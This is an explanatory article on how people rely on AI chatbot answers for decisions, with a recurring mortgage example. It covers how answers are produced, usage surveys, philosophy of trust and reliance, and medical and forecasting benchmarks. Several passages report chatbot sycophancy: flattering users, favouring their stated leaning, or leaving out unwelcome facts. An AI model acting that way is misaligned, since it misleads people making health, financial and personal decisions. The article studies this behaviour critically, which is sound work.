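# Relying on AI answers in decisions, and citing them to support existing views

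## How a chatbot produces an answer, and what people use it to decide

An AI chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. The American company OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, to the public in November 2022. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. People now ask these programs questions they used to take to a search engine, a friend or a professional, many of them just before a decision, such as whether to see a doctor about a rash or accept a job in another city. Some people also show the answer to others to justify a choice or support an opinion they already held.

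How much weight such an answer deserves depends partly on how it came about. An ordinary question will serve as the example: "Should I refinance my mortgage now?" (To refinance is to replace a home loan with a new one, usually for a lower interest rate, and to pay fees for the switch.)

### From question to answer

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and two American universities, describes the model as a mathematical function. Its input is the text so far, and its output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The chatbot's software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the reply is complete.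 The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can bring different replies.

The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the model's weights, which developers set in two rounds. In the first, pre-training, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. That text will contain plenty about refinancing, such as explanations of fees, homeowners' forum posts, and newspaper columns from years when rates were falling. But it includes nothing written after the developers stopped collecting it, and mortgage rates keep changing. *Mortgage Rates Move Down* (2025), from Freddie Mac, the American company that surveys the rates weekly, puts the average 30-year fixed rate at 6.19% on December 4, 2025, down from 6.69% a year before. On a 30-year loan of $300,000, that difference comes to about $98 a month. If someone who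 had borrowed at the older rate had asked about refinancing that December, a reply that drew only on year-old text would have shown nothing to gain.

A model fresh from pre-training is also a poor assistant. It continues text, so it may follow a question about mortgages with another question about mortgages. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that raters prefer. Among the methods Chatterji and colleagues list, developers can train the model on examples of ideal replies, reward it according to a second model's grades, or reward it for matching an answer known to be correct. The last method works for calculating a monthly payment but not for "Should I refinance?", where the right answer depends on how long the person will stay in the house and how much uncertainty they can tolerate. For questions like that, the reward has to come largely from what a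 grader likes, and a grader can like a reply because it is clear and warm and sounds confident.

The system prompt comes next. It contains standing instructions from the developer or operator, which the model reads before the user's question. Anthropic publishes some of its own. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German-language page with the instructions in English, tells the model to answer financial and legal questions with the facts a person needs "rather than confident recommendations", and to add that it is not a financial advisor. So the mortgage question will probably get a set of considerations rather than a yes or no. The same prompt puts the limit of the model's reliable knowledge at the end of June 2026 and tells it to point to web search for anything newer. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is stricter about children's over-the-counter medicines,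 telling the model not to give a dose from memory if it cannot find the product's label.

Users rarely see all of these instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the others. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about a behaviour he could not find in the published text, the reply listed further blocks of instructions on memory, past chats and web search. This is consistent with the company's account, though a model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself.

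If web search is on, the software runs a query and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input. For the mortgage question, this may supply the current rate, which is better than relying on the model's memory. It may also supply text from a page where a lender encourages people to refinance now.

The chatbot may also add stored notes about the user. Claude has one setting that builds a memory from earlier chats and another that lets the model search them. A note from March about a tight household budget could lead the chatbot to favor lower monthly payments on a loan, even if the user has since had a raise and would rather pay it off early.

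The last influence on the answer is the wording of the question. "Should I refinance now?" and "Rates have finally dropped, so I should refinance now, right?" describe the same loan, but the second also reveals the answer the user hopes for. Zuo, Wan and Wang measured this effect in medicine in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*. They had one language model play the patient in 1,273 cases from a question set for the American medical licensing exam, first giving a neutral account and then speaking as someone convinced of a particular wrong diagnosis. The convinced patient still had the contrary facts to offer but played them down. Across six models, diagnostic accuracy fell by between 7 and 39 percentage points, and more than a third of the errors matched the patient's mistaken diagnosis. All six models date from 2024, and the weaker ones lost the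 most accuracy, so the size of the drop is probably out of date. The mechanism remains, because the user's words are part of the text that the model continues.

When the model begins its reply, its input is one long document containing instructions, notes, search results and the conversation. Different people can alter different parts of it, and the user wrote only some of it.

### Hallucination and sycophancy

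Research on chatbots often uses the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented event or citation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the company's researchers. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. The accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reports a test in which another model was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but nothing in any single reply showed that the date was wrong.

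(The year-old mortgage rate, stated as today's, would fit the definition too. It differs in origin, since the figure was accurate when someone first wrote it down, and a web search will usually put it right.)

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. For example, a chatbot that has heard only one side of a quarrel might tell the user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which gives this example, found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. A Claude model judged the replies, so these percentages are rough. Anthropic also reports that a newer model's rate on relationship questions was half its predecessor's.

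A sycophantic reply need not contain any false statement. It can give four sound reasons to refinance and leave out the fees.

### How many people ask, and about what

In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that more than 1 billion people used ChatGPT. A year earlier, Chatterji and colleagues had counted 700 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's adults. In the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them daily. In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) found 51%, a rise that could be sampling noise. Even more adults see AI answers without looking for them. In February, 60% told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

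Chatterji and colleagues sorted about a million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025 by what the user wanted. They labelled 49% "asking", which they define as seeking information or clarification to inform a decision. Most of the rest asked for work such as an email or some code. The definition of "asking" is generous, since nobody can tell from a message whether a decision followed. Anthropic's researchers counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives ("Should I…?"), and arrived at roughly 6%. The two companies have different users, but most of the gap presumably comes from the definitions. "What are the usual closing costs?" counts under the first definition but not the second, though the answer may settle the decision for the person who asks.

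According to Pew's February figures, 38% of employed American adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Chatterji and colleagues matched work messages to a US government list of job activities, and "making decisions and solving problems" ranked in the top five for nearly all occupations, including management. Their sample excludes business, enterprise and education accounts, so it does not include a doctor using a hospital's licence or an official using a ministry's. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks, but this is only a hint that people use chatbots for medical decisions, since documentation is a different task from choosing a treatment.

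The evidence on law is more about people with legal problems than about lawyers. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) examined 1,367 chatbot conversations with legal content and found that in 71% of them users sought practical or personal guidance, most often about what they could or should do. Immigration was the largest topic, followed by criminal law. In nearly a third of the guidance conversations, the user asked for guidance only after the opening message.

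Health is the best-measured private use. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults in Pew's June survey use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to find out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Only 20% said yes in February, when Pew asked simply about "medical advice", but much of that gap is likely due to the wording. The American broadcaster PBS interviewed one user, an assistant principal named Wilson who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and uses ChatGPT and Copilot to judge whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment. PBS also cites a February poll by the health research group KFF in which about eight in ten adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and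 about three in ten from AI.

Personal-guidance conversations in Anthropic's sample were less often about relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%) than about health and wellness (27%) and careers (26%). Only 1.9% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified were about relationships and personal reflection, but ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so that share would be about 50 million a day. One in ten American adults told Pew that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. In the experiment reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of the 121 participants asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, though they were not a representative sample of the public.

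American surveys and company logs do not describe everyone. Another paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) drew on 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Most use was personal in all four countries, and local needs included religion and earning money online. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyzed a public collection of conversations and found that practical guidance made up 14.7% of the Australian chats, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's worldwide figures. This gap may have little to do with Australians, because collections differ in whose conversations they include.

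### A good answer and a good use of it

Most worry about chatbots concerns whether the answer is good, meaning that it is true, up to date, and covers what matters in the person's situation. Whether the person uses the answer well is a separate question, as the mortgage example shows.

Suppose the borrower from December 2025 faces $5,000 in fees. The chatbot searches for the current rate, finds 6.19%, and correctly replies that saving $98 a month will recover the fees in about 51 months. The borrower, who already planned to sell the house in two years, focuses on the $98 a month, refinances, and sells long before recovering the fees. By contrast, suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a neighbour who locked in 3% in 2021 that the current rate is 6.69%, and the neighbour keeps the old loan. An error in an answer does harm only if it changes what the person does, and here keeping the loan was right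 at either rate because both are far above 3%.

Slanted answers can also be harmless, or even helpful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of choices drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing a portfolio or forecasting the stock market. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than they did without the chatbot, by 0.22 standard deviations, and on tasks with a correct answer their accuracy rose by 0.12. The evidence suggests that users most likely took in the information and allowed for the flattery. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, the convergence shrank. Nobody in the experiment was deciding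 whether to leave a partner, and it would be rash to assume the result applies to that decision.

Surveys rarely separate what people think of a chatbot's answer from what they do with it. Pew found that 95% of Americans who use chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful, which measures their impression of it. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese come closer to measuring behaviour. In their Gallup survey from late 2025, 14% of people who had recently used AI for health said its advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days, although only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Whether those people chose badly depends on what the chatbot told them and what was wrong with them, since skipping a visit saves time if they have a cold but could be fatal if they have chest pain.

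## Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Gallup's figures for skipped visits and for strong trust can differ so much because the first measures reliance and the second measures trust. Trust is an attitude towards a source, while reliance means acting on its answer, whatever one feels about the source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) mentions a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice. Someone who generally trusts an adviser may also turn down one piece of advice.

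### What trust adds to reliance

Much of the modern philosophical discussion goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which points out that people can go on relying on others after they stop trusting them. After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and may count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. On Baier's account, they have stopped relying on other people's good will. The difference between trust and reliance also shows when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, as they would be by a stopped clock. But he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will towards them. A friend who promised to wake them and didn't bother would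 have let them down, and might have betrayed them.

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission called for "trustworthy AI", and meant the technology itself as well as the people behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, replies that this is in effect a category mistake, like calling a number heavy. The argument runs as follows:

1. Trusting someone to do something involves confidence that they will do it, a belief that they are competent to do it, and vulnerability if they fail.
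2. It also involves the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about motive: that they will act out of goodwill, or out of a commitment for which one can hold them responsible.
3. People can be confident in an AI system and vulnerable to its errors, and the system can be competent.
4. But goodwill requires being moved by the fact that somebody is counting on you, and an AI system feels nothing.
5. Commitment requires an agent whom one can properly blame. When an AI system does harm, the blame belongs to the people who developed, deployed or used it.
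6. So people can rely on AI, but they cannot trust it.

Some theorists define trust as a rational prediction of what someone will do, whatever their motive. By that definition people can certainly trust AI, but Ryan denies that such prediction is trust. The counterexample is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, but it would be strange to say that they trust him.

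The premise about goodwill is the weaker part of this argument. The philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for their professionalism without expecting any particular goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, one of the writers on whom Ryan draws, as holding that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". The examples she gives in that passage, though, are firms and government bodies, not computers. Ryan also largely asserts, rather than argues, that AI feels nothing, and he limits the claim to "narrow" AI built for specific tasks. That limit was natural in 2020, but it no longer fits a program that will discuss a mortgage, a rash and a quarrel.

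The premise about blame is more convincing. If a chatbot misstates the refinancing fees, the borrower can complain to the company, but no one can hold the chatbot itself accountable. Ryan accepts that people can trust the company. The practical worry is that talk of trustworthy AI lets the company avoid responsibility.

The test of betrayal distinguishes trust from reliance less clearly than it seems to. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote "betrayed, or at least let down", and that most later writers have ignored the milder phrase. Few people would call a wrong figure for closing costs a betrayal, even if it came from a human adviser they trusted.

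A different account of trust does apply to tools. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen defines trusting a source on some subject as having a settled disposition not to question what it delivers. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it, because they test it at every step. On a pavement, the same person trusts the ground and thinks about something else. The disposition can survive an occasional doubt, and it can also disappear while reliance continues. After a head-on collision, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their intentions, but could no longer stop worrying about them.

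Nguyen offers this as one form of trust alongside the kind Baier describes, so both accounts can be true of the same person. A borrower who copies the chatbot's 6.19% into a spreadsheet without opening the page it came from trusts the chatbot in Nguyen's sense, even if Ryan is right that it has no goodwill to offer. Nguyen's sense is more useful to someone about to make a decision, because it describes something they do and could do differently. In this sense, being gullible towards technology means letting a tool into one's thinking too readily. Nguyen's example is Google Search, whose workings could change without its users knowing. A chatbot's developer can likewise change the model or its instructions between one question and the next.

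### Testimony or instrument reading

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for what people are told by others and believe on that basis. A thermometer reading also informs people, but it isn't testimony, because nobody is telling them anything. Whether a chatbot's answer is more like testimony or a thermometer reading affects how much a user should know before believing it. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses the philosopher Tyler Burge's view that people are entitled to accept what others present as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. Before trusting an unfamiliar gauge, though, almost anyone would want to know whether somebody had calibrated it.

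A chatbot's answer doesn't closely match either testimony or an instrument reading. It resembles testimony because it comes in sentences, often with reasons. But on one view of testimony, the speaker takes responsibility for what the listener comes to believe, and nobody at the company has even seen the sentence the user is reading. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its reading doesn't depend on the temperature the user hopes for. In Zuo and colleagues' study, by contrast, chatbots gave worse diagnoses to simulated patients who were convinced of a wrong one.

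The sourced and unsourced parts of a chatbot's answer are probably best judged separately. If the chatbot gives a mortgage rate and links to Freddie Mac's page, the rate is Freddie Mac's testimony, and the borrower can check whether the chatbot copied it correctly. The unsourced part is closer to an instrument reading, and deserves as much belief as the chatbot's record on that kind of question supports.

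Facts about a source can override a default of trusting or distrusting it. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. It is reasonable to believe the descriptions until one looks and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. A chatbot that states today's mortgage rate with web search turned off is in much the same position as that speaker.

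### Goldman's five tests

Relying on someone who knows more than you do is a problem with human experts too. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons and could not assess them anyway. Goldman replies that a layperson can lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. He lists five possible sources of such reasons for a novice choosing between rival experts. A borrower faces a similar choice when a mortgage broker urges refinancing and a chatbot advises waiting.

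The borrower could start with the arguments. Some are easy to check directly, since anyone can divide the fees by the monthly saving. A chatbot does well here because it will show its arithmetic as often as the user asks. A forecast of next year's interest rates is harder to check. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the idea of settling such disputes for oneself "extremely unpromising", because training gives experts an advantage.

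Goldman suggests judging how each side argues instead, for instance by noticing that one side rebuts every point and the other rebuts none. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a doubtful sign of expertise even in people, and cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's remark that demeanour is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it. Post-training resembles such a market because it rewards replies that graders like. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right, so its polish is almost no evidence that it is right.

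A second expert's agreement supports the first expert's opinion only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Agreement from a thousand of them adds no support to the guru's opinion. Similarly, a borrower who asks three more chatbots the same question may gain no extra support from their agreement, because the models have learned from much of the same text.

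Goldman treats credentials as a special case of agreement, because examiners certify trainees who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. Chatbots take exams too, but they hold no licences. A human candidate usually has supervised practice as well as an exam result, and can later lose the licence. A model's score on the same exam is good evidence of how well it answers similar questions, but weaker evidence of how well it would answer a worried person who leaves out half their symptoms.

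The broker may have a financial interest in the borrower's decision, such as a commission if the borrower refinances. Goldman shows how much such interests can matter with a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. A chatbot earns no commission, but the company that trained it has interests, and so may the business that wrote its system prompt or the lender whose page turned up in its search. The borrower can ask the broker about commission, but would find it much harder to learn who has influenced a chatbot's answer, and in which direction.

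Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, and he explains how a novice could judge one. In his example, very few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person must have some special knowledge.

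Track record is the best evidence available for judging whether to trust a chatbot, because researchers can test the same model on thousands of questions with known answers, far more than a human adviser would agree to answer. But one model's record may not hold for its successor, and a good record in arithmetic doesn't show that a model is reliable on local property law. Some advice can never be checked. For example, a person who leaves a partner on a chatbot's suggestion will not find out how staying would have gone.

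### Indifference to truth

A borrower might accept all this and still object that a chatbot isn't trying to be right. Hicks, Humphries and Slater make this argument in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They reject both "lying" and "hallucinating" as descriptions of how a chatbot produces falsehoods, and prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's definition, which Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, depends on the speaker's purpose. A liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may even say something true. Hicks and colleagues argue that a language model cannot be concerned with truth, and that its designers built it to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. If they are right, the label applies to every answer, accurate or false, including the 6.19%.

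*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a Springer Nature Communities post replying to the paper, objects that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to a system that is not an agent. This seems a fair objection to the insult, since a program with no purposes cannot be disguising them. But such a program also does not care whether its answer is true, and that is what matters to the user.

A reliabilist would say that relying on the answer can still be reasonable. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. The person in Santa Fe who believes the eclipse forecaster doesn't understand the forecaster's method and knows only that a list of past forecasts came true. The source doesn't need a concern for truth either, since a thermometer can be reliable without one. Developers can also train a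 model to give true answers more often without giving it any concern for truth, as they do when they reward it for matching answers known to be correct.

The essay *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, in Scientific American, takes the opposite view, that trust rests on social norms and basic predictability, and that designers typically build AI with neither. This may well be right for trust in Baier's sense. The reliabilist has the better case about reliance, but that case depends on someone having measured the AI's accuracy on similar questions, which isn't always possible. The charge of indifference also provides a useful warning about tone, since a guess can sound as sure as a fact, as the three birthdays given for Adam Tauman Kalai did.

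### Measuring appropriate reliance

Users can't work out which of an AI's answers are wrong from its track record, even an excellent one. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from errors that have a pattern. If the errors are random, nobody can spot them, so the best policy is to always follow the AI if it does better than the user on average and never follow it if it does worse. If the errors have a pattern, a person may be able to catch some of them, and then judging case by case works better. Appropriate reliance, in the ordinary sense, means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong.

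To measure it, one has to know what the person thought beforehand. Someone who ends up agreeing with a correct chatbot may have held the same view all along. So Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, then show them the advice, then let them answer again. They set aside every case in which the advice matched the first answer, and compute two ratios from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
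- Relative self-reliance: of the cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice, the share in which the person holds firm.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each answer the same 40 yes-or-no questions about whether a symptom needs a doctor, and then see a chatbot's advice. Their first answers are identical.

| First judgement | Chatbot's advice | Questions | Ana's final answer right | Ben's final answer right |
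|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Ana's relative AI reliance is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Ben's figures are 90% and 37.5%. Both finish with 30 right answers, more than the 26 they each got alone or the 28 the chatbot got. A test of final accuracy alone would show no difference between them, but Ben gave up five right answers because of the chatbot's advice and Ana only two, while Ana ignored good advice four times and Ben once. If the next version of the chatbot made more mistakes, Ben's accuracy would probably fall more than Ana's.

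The two ratios need to be read together, because someone who always follows the chatbot scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. When the advice contradicted their own verdict, participants switched to it in about 30% of cases where it was right and kept their verdict in about 72% of cases where it was wrong. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the second figure means they accepted wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as right advice. This suggests that participants tended to stick with their own verdicts and barely distinguished right advice from wrong, although the researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

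A second group also saw which words had influenced the classifier. They did slightly better, accepting correct advice in 39% of cases and wrong advice in 31%. Only the increase in accepting correct advice was statistically significant, and only barely.

The researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" only for cases in which a person and AI together do better than either would alone. Ana and Ben meet that standard, but neither group in the experiment did. The experiment made it difficult to meet, because the researchers had chosen reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time, though the classifier was normally right 86% of the time, and they had not told participants how accurate it was. Appropriate reliance is harder to measure in everyday chatbot use, because many people ask before they have formed a view, which leaves no first judgement to compare, and the right answer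 may not be known for years.

### A task, a user and a stake

The ratios describe one person using one system on one set of questions. Ben would get different ratios on tax questions, and a nurse would get different ratios on Ben's 40 symptoms. The ratios also count every wrong answer equally, although one may lead to a needless appointment and another to an untreated heart attack. Schemmer and colleagues therefore say that what levels are good enough depends on the task.

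The question "Can AI be trusted?" doesn't specify who is trusting the AI or with what. Baier's analysis of trust includes both, since it describes trust as A trusting B with some valued thing C. She adds that B should stay within the limits of that trust, and gives the example of a babysitter who oversteps them by deciding that the nursery would look better purple and starting to paint it. Similarly, a borrower can trust a chatbot with the arithmetic without letting it make the decision.

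How reliable an answer has to be depends on what is at stake and what other sources are available. A chatbot that is right 95 times in 100 is good enough for choosing a film, but not for deciding whether two medicines are safe together when a pharmacist is a phone call away. So the borrower would do better to ask something narrower, such as whether this chatbot can work out how long the savings will take to cover $5,000 in fees. It can do this for a borrower who will check the division and knows when they plan to sell the house.

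## How often the answers are right, and whether decisions improve

Researchers have tested AI against professionals on many questions with known answers. In medicine and forecasting, AI has done well enough that deferring to it can seem like the only sensible policy.

### The record in diagnosis and forecasting

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the best-known medical result in October, for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step, as a doctor would. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The AI starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case record, or makes up a realistic result if the record has none. When the AI commits to a diagnosis, another program, the judge, scores it against the true one from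 1 to 5, counting 4 or 5 as correct.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 hard cases published in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

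Some of this comes from the system's design. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" that runs a simulated panel of experts, which chooses what to ask and revises its theories as results come in. But in the preprint of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of the cases right without the orchestrator. One version of MAI-DxO scored 79.9% and spent less than a third as much on tests, so the orchestrator's main benefit in that comparison was lower testing costs.

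AI's lead was smaller in a study that used real emergency patients. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the details of patients the hospital had already treated. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage (the first sorting of patients by urgency) to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

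Ordinary chatbots have also outscored some specialist software. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a comparison from Nature Medicine in which Gemini answered 97.4% of American medical licensing questions correctly. OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two tools made for clinicians, answered 89.6% and 88.4% correctly.

Forecasting is a useful check on these results, because nobody knows the answer when the test takes place, so no model can have read it in training. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits automated forecasters, or bots, against paid professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by about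 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar verdict from a separate test. (Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.)

Most people who consult a chatbot are neither physicians nor professional forecasters. If AI matches or beats those professionals, it presumably outperforms these users by a wider margin. Someone who always took the AI's answer over their own guess on questions of this kind would then be right more often.

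### Whether the user's question resembles the test

This argument holds only if the user's question resembles those in the test, the AI stays as accurate when the user is the one describing the problem, and the question has a right answer. Someone who follows every answer doesn't need to know which ones are weak, but they would need to know this to do better than the AI alone or to catch the one mistake that would be disastrous.

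Medical journals publish cases that are instructive and have often baffled somebody, while a person who asks a chatbot about a rash most likely has something common. MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians fell from 47 percentage points on the journal's cases to 33 on the more typical ones. The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they were generalists. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that they were not specialists working together, which is how a hospital might handle such a strange case. The physicians' 36% is therefore the wrong baseline for a patient who could otherwise see a team of specialists. It is closer for a patient whose alternative is one busy family doctor, and far too high for one who would otherwise guess.

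The forecasting bots that matched the professionals were a team of the ten best. Wilson also reports that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places. A person who asks one chatbot whether mortgage rates will fall gets a single bot's forecast rather than that of the ten best, and has no way of knowing how that chatbot would have ranked.

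The price on a prediction market, where people bet on events, may be a better source than either, and users can look it up where a market exists. Some ForecastBench questions come from these markets, and forecasters receive the current price with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzes 527 forecasters, human and machine, and finds that none reliably beat the price they had been given. An AI system and the superforecasters' median came close, so parity between them could mean that both stay near the price.

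The format of the questions also matters. In the comparison that eMarketer summarises, Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing questions and 79.3% on open-ended medical conversations. The two tests use different scoring, so the difference isn't a clean measure of lost accuracy, but the open-ended test is closer to what users do.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to advise people on, among other things, how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on written cases and found that it underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test forced the chatbot to choose A, B, C or D and stopped it from asking clarifying questions, which no ordinary user would do. They gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, both in exam form and as messages like those a patient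 might write, and the models' scores shifted with the format. This is a good reason to distrust the 51.6% as a forecast for real users, but the second test doesn't provide a better figure, since no patients took part in it either.

Newer models still make errors on serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. The best of them, GPT-5.5, answered many questions acceptably and gave the most consistent replies when asked again. But all three sometimes underestimated the urgency of a case or left out warning signs, and they made major safety errors mainly in acute, high-risk cases. Because most questions are easy, a good average across all of them would hide these errors, and it is less useful to a person who is struggling to breathe than to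 one with a mild cough.

### What happens to accuracy in a conversation

In all the medical tests so far, someone other than a patient described the problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people describe it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone at home with symptoms and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to one of three chatbots or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a web search. Each person had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind the choice.

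When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

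GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but the transcripts show that it did so in only 66% of conversations with people. A good part of the loss therefore occurred before the model replied, because it had less information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important. More accuracy was lost after the reply, because users often left the right condition out of their final answer even though it had come up in the conversation. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users kept an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at keeping the correct suggestions.

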